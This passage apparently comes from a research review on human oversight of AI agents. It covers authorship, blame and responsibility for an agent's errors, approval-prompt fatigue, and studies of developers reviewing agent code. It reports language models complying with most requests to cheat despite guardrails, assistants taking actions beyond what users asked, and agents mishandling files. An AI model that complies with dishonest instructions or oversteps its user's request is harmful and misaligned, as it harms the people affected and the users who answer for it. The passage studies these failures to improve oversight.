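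These results fit the idea that people who feel less agency monitor outcomes less closely, but they don't establish it, because in each experiment the partner's presence could have lowered agency and monitoring separately. Beyer and colleagues propose roughly this kind of model, in which thinking about what the other player might do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that difficulty reduces both agency and monitoring. Participants also had no errors to find, because the game showed them how many points they had lost.

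Another experiment suggests that it matters less who made an error than whom it affects. Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, had 24 people play notes in turn with a partner, whom they believed to be a person in some rounds and a computer in others. The partner played a wrong note half the time. People tend to slow down after seeing an error, and the researchers measured this as

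slowing = (response time after an error − response time after a correct note) / average of the two

Participants slowed by about 9 per cent when the two notes formed a shared melody and a wrong note lost them a point, and by about 4 per cent when the partner's note did not affect their score. Whether they thought the partner was human did not significantly change how much they slowed, and a further analysis gave moderate support for it having no effect.

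If this carries over to agents, Ruth could react to a mistake in the reply without feeling that she wrote it, as long as she cared whether the trainer turned up. But Musco's participants could recognise every error at once because a cue told them which note the partner should play, whereas Ruth had no such cue for the trainer's availability.

### Whether distance helps

A weaker sense of authorship could improve checking if people are more critical of other people's work than of their own. The choice-blindness experiments give some reason to think they are, because people defended answers they had rejected when those answers were labelled as their own choice. But to test whether the label caused this, researchers would need to give the same answers to people who believed someone else had chosen them.

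Several studies have changed what reviewers believe about who wrote a piece of code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but some participants saw certain passages labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, in the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure how closely people read, did not change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracking showed only that they had spent more time on it.

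The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it, some to check whether the code matched it. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from having more to compare rather than from suspicion of the AI. Participants who trusted AI more tended to look for untidy code, while those who trusted it less tended to look for faulty logic. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped them find more faults.

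In another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), telling reviewers that the author had used AI did not change how effective they thought the code was or how competent they thought its author was, but telling them that the author was senior changed both. The researchers studied people for whom using AI was normal, and contrast their result with earlier studies that found a penalty for disclosing AI use. Suspicion of AI may fade as people get used to it, along with any extra care it prompted.

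In both experiments, the reviewers checked code someone else had submitted. The results therefore concern how people treat an AI's work compared with a stranger's, and provide little evidence about whether people check work less carefully when it feels like their own.

Not having written the work themselves may not help people notice errors much if the work looks good. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people preparing scientific abstracts made smaller edits to AI-written ones than to human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. When they did not know the source, they thought the AI's text was closer to being ready to submit. They also edited less when they found a text more readable. This could have been good judgement, since a better draft needs fewer changes, and the study did not measure errors. But readable text can still contain factual errors.

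### Other reasons for missing errors

People may also check less because checking does not seem worth the effort. As a rough model, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the loss this would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose Ruth's agent makes a serious mistake in one email in 50, a quick read would catch 40 per cent of these, and each one takes an hour to put right. Reading an email then saves her 0.02 × 0.4 × 60 = 0.48 minutes on average. It is worth doing only if it takes less than half a minute.

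**Repeated success** makes users think errors are less likely. Automation researchers call over-reliance on systems that seldom fail complacency. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the difficulty of supervising such systems, where human interventions are rare but critically important. Somon and colleagues cite research in which people's minds wandered more often after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. One of Dissanayake's interviewees described checking an AI's work at first, then handing the work over once the AI seemed to be doing well. This need not be a mistake, unless people extend the AI's good record to a different kind of task, such as from finding free dates to making promises for trainers.

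The programming experiment is a weak test of complacency because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had little chance to get used to the agent succeeding. They still missed most silent defects.

**Lack of skill** makes people less likely to notice errors. Among Dissanayake's participants, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The less experienced programmers' confidence was not correspondingly lower, so they had little warning that the code was too hard for them.

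People may check delegated work less when the stakes are low or they are short of time. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort, and interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry. These are people's own explanations, and the researchers did not vary the stakes or the time available.

In the same model, a weak sense of authorship could lower L, because Ruth may give less weight to the loss from a wrong date if she thinks of it as the agent's mistake. Proxy agency would lower p instead, because an action that looks familiar seems less likely to be wrong.

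None of this fully explains the misses in the programming experiment. People who skip a check because it isn't worth the trouble should still realise an error may have slipped through. Most of Dissanayake's participants who missed a defect did check the code and then felt sure it was right, so they seem to have misjudged what their checks could show.

Authorship does not obviously explain this either. The agent wrote the first version of the code in all six tasks, yet the success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the defect, and nearly doubled between rounds. The sense of authorship may have varied too, but only a large variation would explain these differences.

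### Testing whether authorship is the cause

To find out whether authorship affects oversight, researchers need to measure both in the same people. None of the following studies did:

| Study | Authorship | Response to errors or bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No ratings reported | Defects fixed |
| Khojah and colleagues | Varied with an AI label | Time spent looking; faults found not scored |
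| *Where AI Use Is Normalized* | Varied with an AI label | None; participants judged code and author |
| Beyer and colleagues (2017) | Sense of agency measured | Brain response to losses |
| Chi and colleagues | Ownership rated | None; participants reported acting on goals |

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-generated code, mentions other controlled experiments on how authorship labels affect particular decisions. But a label changes who people believe wrote something, which is different from how much they feel the work is their own.

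A better experiment would change only the participants' sense of authorship. Participants could read two reasonable plans for answering a week of scheduling emails. Half would choose a plan. Each of the others would get a plan that one of the choosers had picked, but would believe a computer had selected it. An agent would then appear to write the emails, but the researchers would have prepared them in advance with several errors, including false promises like the one about the trainer. People with the same plan would see the same emails and background information, have the same time to read them and earn the same payment for each error they found.

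Choosing should make the emails feel more like people's own, since Didion's participants reported much more control when they had picked the direction themselves. The researchers would ask people how much the emails felt like their own before they started checking, because finding errors might change the answer. They would ask only half of each group, in case the question prompted people to check more carefully.

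Researchers could test complacency in the same experiment by first showing half of each group a long run of correct emails and the other half a run with some obvious failures. They could also vary the payment and the time limit, and test beforehand how well people understood the schedule. If the choosers felt more like authors and found more errors, authorship would probably help oversight, whereas if they found fewer, distance from the work would probably help. If they felt more like authors but found the same number, and a run of successes made both groups worse at finding errors, complacency would be the better explanation.

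The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because people can find more errors simply by objecting to more sentences. A standard measure of the ability to tell errors from correct text is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags 60 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct sentences has a d′ of about 1.5. So does someone who flags 80 per cent of the errors and 25 per cent of the correct sentences. The second person catches more errors but is no better at recognising them. Feeling like an author might make people less willing to object without making them any less able to see what is wrong, and an agent's designer would need to know which had happened.

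Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose non-choosers find a planted error 40 per cent of the time and choosers 55 per cent. With one error per person, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per person would reduce that number. With one error per person and groups of 36, researchers would probably find no significant difference even if authorship had this large an effect.

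## Whether people take responsibility for what an agent did

Even if Ruth could not have caught the mistake in her agent's email, somebody has to deal with it once the trainer complains. Taking responsibility can mean several things. Ruth may feel responsible, thinking the mistake is partly her doing. She may accept the blame, or at least accept that it is her job to ring the trainer and put things right with Daniel. Or she may act responsibly beforehand, by not giving the agent an instruction that leaves it free to make promises for other people. She may do one of these without the others, since people sometimes feel terrible about a mistake and do nothing, or repair damage they don't think they caused.

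*Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may be too quick to offload responsibility onto AI systems and tell themselves that "the system decided". One interviewee in the programming study had a similar worry. Experiments only partly support this warning. People who delegate usually still say they feel responsible, but some ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves.

### Commanders and the people who obey them

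*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) studied people who order someone else to cause harm. It tested 36 women in groups of three, with each woman playing the commander, the executor and the "victim" in turn. The executor pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the executor five euro cents, while the other did neither. A tone followed each key press after 200 to 800 milliseconds. In one condition, the executor chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the executor which key to press, and both earned money for each shock.

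Participants rated themselves 89 per cent responsible when they chose freely and pressed the key themselves, and 41 per cent responsible when they followed orders. When they gave the orders, they rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible, which was not significantly lower than when they chose and acted themselves.

The results for intentional binding were different. Executors judged the gap between their key press and the tone to be shorter when they had chosen the key (437 milliseconds) than when they had obeyed an order (487), which indicates a stronger feeling of agency. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they had given the order (477) or only watched (475). By this measure, commanders did not gain the feeling of agency that executors lost.

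Pagliari and colleagues conclude from this experiment that ordering someone to act inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility, but the commanders' ratings do not support that. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they should feel responsible and answered accordingly. That is possible, but binding may mostly reflect what people believe about causes, so it is not obviously a better guide than the ratings to how responsible commanders felt.

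In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key, so that they made a movement too. Binding again showed no benefit from having made the decision, but the ratings varied widely. Commanders felt 90 per cent responsible when the executor had to obey, 64 per cent when a computer randomly decided which order the executor saw, and 42 per cent when the executor was free to disobey. Executors still followed about two thirds of the orders in that last condition. (Commanders also earned nothing from the shocks in it, which may have lowered their ratings further.)

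People therefore seem to feel more responsible for an order the more it determines what happens. Similarly, Didion's participants mostly disowned movements that followed a general command. Ruth told her agent to keep threads moving and left the rest to it, so she may feel less responsible than a commander whose executor obeys every order.

The commanders' behaviour is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free executors (29.2). In the second, they gave more as executors (36.3) than they ordered as commanders (31.3). Caspar and colleagues speculate that this was because the victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision, so executors could hide behind the commander's instruction. Ruth can similarly hide behind her agent if Daniel knows she has one but can't tell which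 of them wrote a message.

### When the subordinate is a machine

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) compared giving orders to a person with giving orders to a robot, a simple device that pressed whichever button the participant chose. In a third condition, participants only passed the experimenter's orders on to a person.

| Felt responsibility | Ordered a robot | Ordered a person | Passed on an order |
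|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-scanning study (38 people) | 82% | 81% | 56% |
| EEG study (48 people) | 86% | 76% | 56% |

Participants felt at least as responsible when they commanded the robot as when they commanded a person, and in the EEG study they felt significantly more responsible with the robot. One of their brain responses to the victim's pain was also stronger with the robot. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift some responsibility onto another person, but not onto a machine they don't think has intentions. Binding did not differ between the three conditions in the 28 people whose time estimates they could analyse.

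Participants who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks (r = −0.39), but they rated their responsibility after making their choices. Feeling responsible might have restrained them, or those who had ordered many shocks may have played down their responsibility. The comparison between robot and person is better evidence. In the EEG study, participants felt about ten points more responsible with the robot but ordered almost the same number of shocks (22.6 out of 60 with the robot and 22.5 with the person), so feeling more responsible did not lead them to order fewer.

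However, the robot had nothing to decide, while Ruth's agent chose the date and the wording. People may find it easier to blame a machine that seems to make choices.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people behave when they instruct a machine. The study used the die-roll task, in which people see a die roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent per point reported. The rolls were the same for everyone and added up to 35. Honest reports therefore earned 35 cents, while ten reported sixes earned 60.

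In the first study, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine given rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
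| A machine given examples | Picked one of three sets of earlier reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they were about as honest as those who had no choice.

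A participant who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two. Someone who sets a goal can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. But honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation.

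The figure of 15 per cent is close to what chance would produce, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and people setting it at random would have chosen that position about 14 per cent of the time. But people do not seem to have set it at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated this way chose maximum profit. Random choices among the six dishonest positions would have put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

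People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction with 390 people. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, close to the result for rules. Participants did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of other people. In a later experiment, they had to declare income on which they owed a 35 per cent tax, payable to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of it and people to declare 85.0 per cent. The way participants gave instructions therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine received them. Caspar's participants also treated their victims much the same whether a person or a robot carried out their explicit orders.

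The models complied with dishonest requests much more often than people did. In the die-roll task, human subordinates complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing could cost them money, while GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Delegating to these models instead of a human assistant therefore weakens a check on dishonest employers, the risk that the assistant will refuse.

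The researchers then tried guardrails, messages meant to stop the models from cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third explicitly forbade misreporting. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Guardrails reduced cheating overall, but in the die-roll task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's request. Köbis and colleagues consider this discouraging because every task would need its own ban. Today's models may behave differently, but not necessarily more safely, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the guardrails.

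These experiments did not measure the sense of agency, so the link between delegated dishonesty and lost authorship is an inference. At the end of the first study, participants reported how much control, guilt and responsibility they had felt, but the researchers could not clearly interpret such answers in any of their four main studies. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". She may be right, but people might instead feel fully responsible for the extra money and like having an excuse.

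### Sharing blame with an AI

Ruth is dealing with an honest mistake, since she didn't ask her agent to lie. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people may take more responsibility for a mistake when they share the work with an AI than with a person. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. In three of the studies, some or all participants imagined being on the team, with either an AI or a person as their teammate. They took between 7 and 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI.

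Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI works within limits that others have set, so they conclude that the human had more freedom to prevent the mistake. Statistical tests supported this explanation over two others, that the AI threatened people's self-worth and that people thought it lacked a mind.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, and accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake has no consequences. Participants still held themselves less responsible than others. In the fourth study, they assigned 64 points of responsibility to another person with an AI teammate, but 56 to themselves in the same position.

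Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked how observers assign blame when a user tells an AI to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money, observers rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Including the AI's developer in the story reduced how much observers thought the user had caused the harm, but not how much they thought the AI had.

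A vague instruction may therefore protect a user from blame as well as from guilt. Köbis's participants cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the method to the machine, and observers in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the user much less for that kind of instruction. But the user in their story had an innocent goal, and observers might blame a user more if they suspected the vagueness was deliberate.

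The two sets of results seem to conflict, since people shifted responsibility towards the human in one and towards the AI in the other. A likely reason is that Nyilasy's participants did not know who had made the mistake, while Carro and Lagnado told theirs what the AI had chosen to do. If so, Ruth will get more of the blame when nobody can tell what her agent decided than when its decision is on record.

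Users can react in opposite ways to the same arrangement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which participants checked an AI's grading of student tests. One said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade "and we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer because the responsibility was shared.

None of these experiments gave participants a chance to repair the harm at their own expense, so they are weak evidence about whether Ruth would ring the trainer. People may accept blame without being willing to pay, and may expect payment from someone they blame less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

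### Too much blame, or nobody to blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Ruth could easily end up in this position because her name, not the agent's, is on the email. Nyilasy's results suggest that some users would even put themselves in that position.

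Philosophers have also worried about the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued for this in 2004, starting from the premise that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. Nobody can fully control or foresee what a learning system will do, and the system itself cannot deserve blame, so there may be no one to blame when it causes harm.

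*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates a responsibility gap with a case based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its autonomous AI pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The general did not order this, the programmers may not have been able to predict it, and it is hard to see what punishing the AI would achieve.

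Elish's claim about who gets blamed and Matthias's claim about who deserves blame could both be true of the same failure. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may still blame whoever was closest to the failure.

The argument for a gap seems weaker for an office assistant than for the bomber. Ruth could have predicted that an agent free to confirm dates would sooner or later confirm a wrong one, though not that it would promise this trainer for the 14th. She could also have told it not to speak for trainers.

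### Answering for an agent in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds an account of responsibility around this kind of precaution. In its main example, which is close to Ruth's, the head of a research group has an agent that answers routine messages and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each item, the agent would save her little work, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss too much.

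Baum and colleagues therefore argue that part of her duty comes before the agent acts. She should give it a "normative agenda" of rules, limits and values, including conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she should read its logs and the reasons it gave, and revise the agenda. A manager can leave more unsaid with a human secretary, who picks up the office's expectations over time and can say whether she has understood them. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to do either, so users have to spell those expectations out.

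If something still goes wrong, they hold the user to what they call strict moral answerability. She owes the people affected an account of what happened, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Ruth would have to explain to Daniel why her agent was able to make promises for a trainer. If she has a good explanation, she has answered for the email without deserving blame for it. This partly addresses the responsibility gap, because someone still has to account for what happened when nobody deserves blame.

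The account also separates kinds of failure. If Ruth never gave the agent a rule about trainers, that was a failure of specification. If she gave it a rule that the system misinterpreted, that was a failure of translation, and if the agent had the rule and broke it, that was a failure of compliance. If the same error had appeared in last month's logs and she hadn't read them, that was a failure of inspection. Ruth is most responsible if she left out the rule or didn't read the logs, while the company that built the agent is more responsible if the agent misread or broke a clear rule.

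Köbis's experiments give some reason to look at instructions, since most of the dishonesty entered there. But they suggest that explicit instructions are not enough, because about a quarter of the people who had to write rules used them to cheat. The experiments also don't show that a written agenda would prevent honest mistakes. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that such an agenda gives users an illusion of control. Ruth might write twenty careful rules, feel that she had covered everything and stop reading the logs.

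### When users could not have understood the work

It is usually unfair to blame people for errors they could not have recognised. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* summarises a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for something unintended depends on whether a person had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Most of the beginners in Dissanayake's experiment, for example, may have had a duty to check the agent's code but lacked the skill to find its silent defects.

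One reply is that users who could not check an agent's work are to blame for their earlier choice to use it. This is fair if they knew the risk, the stakes were high and they could have done something else. A landlord who has an agent draft a tenancy agreement and sends it to twelve tenants without understanding any of it has taken a risk with their homes. The reply is much weaker for an employee whose company switched the agent on and expects everyone to use it, or for a customer whom the vendor told that the agent was reliable.

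This also matters for Baum and colleagues, because they base answerability on the opportunity to take precautions, and some users have very little. They draw on the theory of meaningful human control, which requires that at least one person who helps design or operate a system understands what it can do and is in a position to take responsibility for it. For a consumer agent, that person is more likely to be someone at the vendor than the user. If the vendor's terms make users responsible for everything, but the settings don't let them limit what the agent promises or spends, users are in Elish's crumple zone.

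It can still be fair to expect users to help repair harm they don't deserve blame for. Ruth can settle the matter of the 14th with two phone calls, and nobody is better placed to make them. If the agent had instead signed a €40,000 contract that she could not have understood or prevented, its use of her account would be a poor reason to make her pay.

Ruth needed no technical understanding to avoid her mistake. She knew that trainers' dates change, and one sentence in her instructions could have made the agent check with her before it spoke for the trainers. It is fair to expect her to answer for the email and to blame her a little for her instructions. If the agent had instead built her a spreadsheet with an error in a formula she could not read, she would still owe her colleagues an explanation, but she would deserve much less blame.

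## Approval prompts and the growth of trust with use

If Ruth's agent had asked her before it sent the reply, she would have had a chance to remember the trainer. Many agents do ask, using an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Designers use these prompts to leave the final decision to a person and to stop mistakes before they do harm. A prompt can leave the decision to a person without stopping the mistake, since Ruth could have pressed "allow" without reading the reply.

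### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its prompts for single actions, according to the company's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

Neither figure shows that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is safe, and a user with perfect judgement would also approve nearly all of it. To tell whether users are careful, we need separate approval rates for safe and unsafe requests.

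*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt each judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. They approved 110 of the 120 harmless requests (91.7 per cent) and 66 of the 120 unsafe ones (55 per cent). Suppose people approved the same share of harmless requests from a real agent, and one request in 1,000 was unsafe. Their overall approval rate would be 91.6 per cent if they refused every unsafe request and 91.7 per cent if they allowed every one, so it would be almost useless as a measure of their oversight.

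Inattention didn't explain all of the volunteers' mistakes either. The prompt they saw gave only a short description of the next step and didn't show the user's original instructions. Another 20 people saw those instructions and a full record of what the agent had done, and they approved 32.5 per cent of the unsafe requests. Their median decision time was 39 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those who saw only the short description.

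### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

People can reject a plan for reasons other than safety. A safe plan may still not be what the user wants, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Most users probably have an opinion about the plan but not about the individual commands.

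Developers give similar reasons for stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 per cent said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it is about to run a risky command. A user who rejects a plan may therefore be defending their own idea of the task rather than looking for danger. To show that users oversee plans better than actions, researchers would have to count how many bad plans users catch, which the 39 per cent figure does not measure.

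### The planted command

Anthropic tested this for single actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in the session, but about 5 per cent did after answering 50 or more prompts.

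Anthropic published these results to justify a product that replaces prompts, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers may also have been less careful than ordinary users, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files or customers at risk. On the other hand, people may try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. With 1,053 testers, chance would typically shift the result by no more than about two percentage points, so the main uncertainty is whether the result applies to people doing their own work.

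The decline during sessions is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

Even a small risk per action adds up. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action. A million prompts then include 1,000 dangerous actions, and the number that users allow depends on the share they catch:

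| Share caught | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 17%, as early in a session | 170 | 830 |
| 13.6%, the average | 136 | 864 |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | 50 | 950 |

The rate of one dangerous action in 1,000 is invented. If it were one in 10,000, about 86 dangerous actions would get through at the average catch rate instead of 864. The example also shows that a refusal is weak evidence that an action was dangerous. Users who approve 97 per cent of prompts refuse 30,000 in every million, and if only 136 of those refusals stop something dangerous, that is about one in 220.

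### Fatigue and other reasons for approving

The usual explanation for such results is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts because they have to answer so many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes attention as a limited budget. A person can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth they are likely to click "approve" whatever the request is. Asking for approval more often could therefore make oversight worse.

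*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, and about a third said they skimmed them. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired of being asked.

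But fatigue can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because about 83 per cent of testers allowed the dangerous command even early in a session. If asking less often only kept people as fresh as they were at the start, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

An experiment with everyday tasks also gives little sign that fewer prompts make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. Others saw only the ten actions an AI reviewer had referred to them, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven. However, 18 prompts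 may be too few to tire anyone.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because they had clearer prompts and more reason for suspicion. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the request. Participants also seem to have considered the consequences. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Allowing the unrequested call was not necessarily a mistake, because many people would be glad of it.

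Prompts for coding agents are often much less clear. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of them show only a raw command on a single line. Users who can't tell what the command will do gain little from reading it slowly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge (some reports involved both).

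Being careful when reviewing code does not seem to help much either. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. These habits are self-reported and may not match what people do.

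### What experienced users do

People who use an agent for months may learn when it needs watching, or they may simply stop watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

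Anthropic suggests that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If this is right, experienced users check fewer actions but are better at choosing which ones to check. Alternatively, they may have grown complacent and interrupt only when something is obviously wrong.

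The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected no more often than before.

Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong in each turn. In Anthropic's later analysis, one instruction from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Expertise in a task is different from experience with an agent, but as an illustration, if new and experienced users differed in the same way, experienced users would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. New users interrupted 5 per cent of turns, which at five actions per turn would be once per 100 actions. Experienced users interrupted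 9 per cent of turns, which at 12 actions per turn would be 0.75 times per 100 actions.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. They supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in automatic approval is equally weak evidence of complacency. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the remaining users would trust it more on average even if nobody had changed their mind. Agents have also improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

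Even well-judged interruptions suit some tasks better than others. Anthropic points out that programmers can usually test an agent's code before releasing it. In a separate sample of agents' actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example. Ruth could not have stopped the reply to Daniel by interrupting the agent after it was sent.

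*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. They approved 30.1 per cent of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. The average number of comments fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

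Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become habituated, because people who still inspected code carefully would have kept commenting as much. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say, and they would find less in better code. The researchers did not measure the code's quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, found that the comments became no less varied, specific or constructive as reviewers gained experience. Better code would explain fewer comments of the same quality at least as well as habituation would.

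### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

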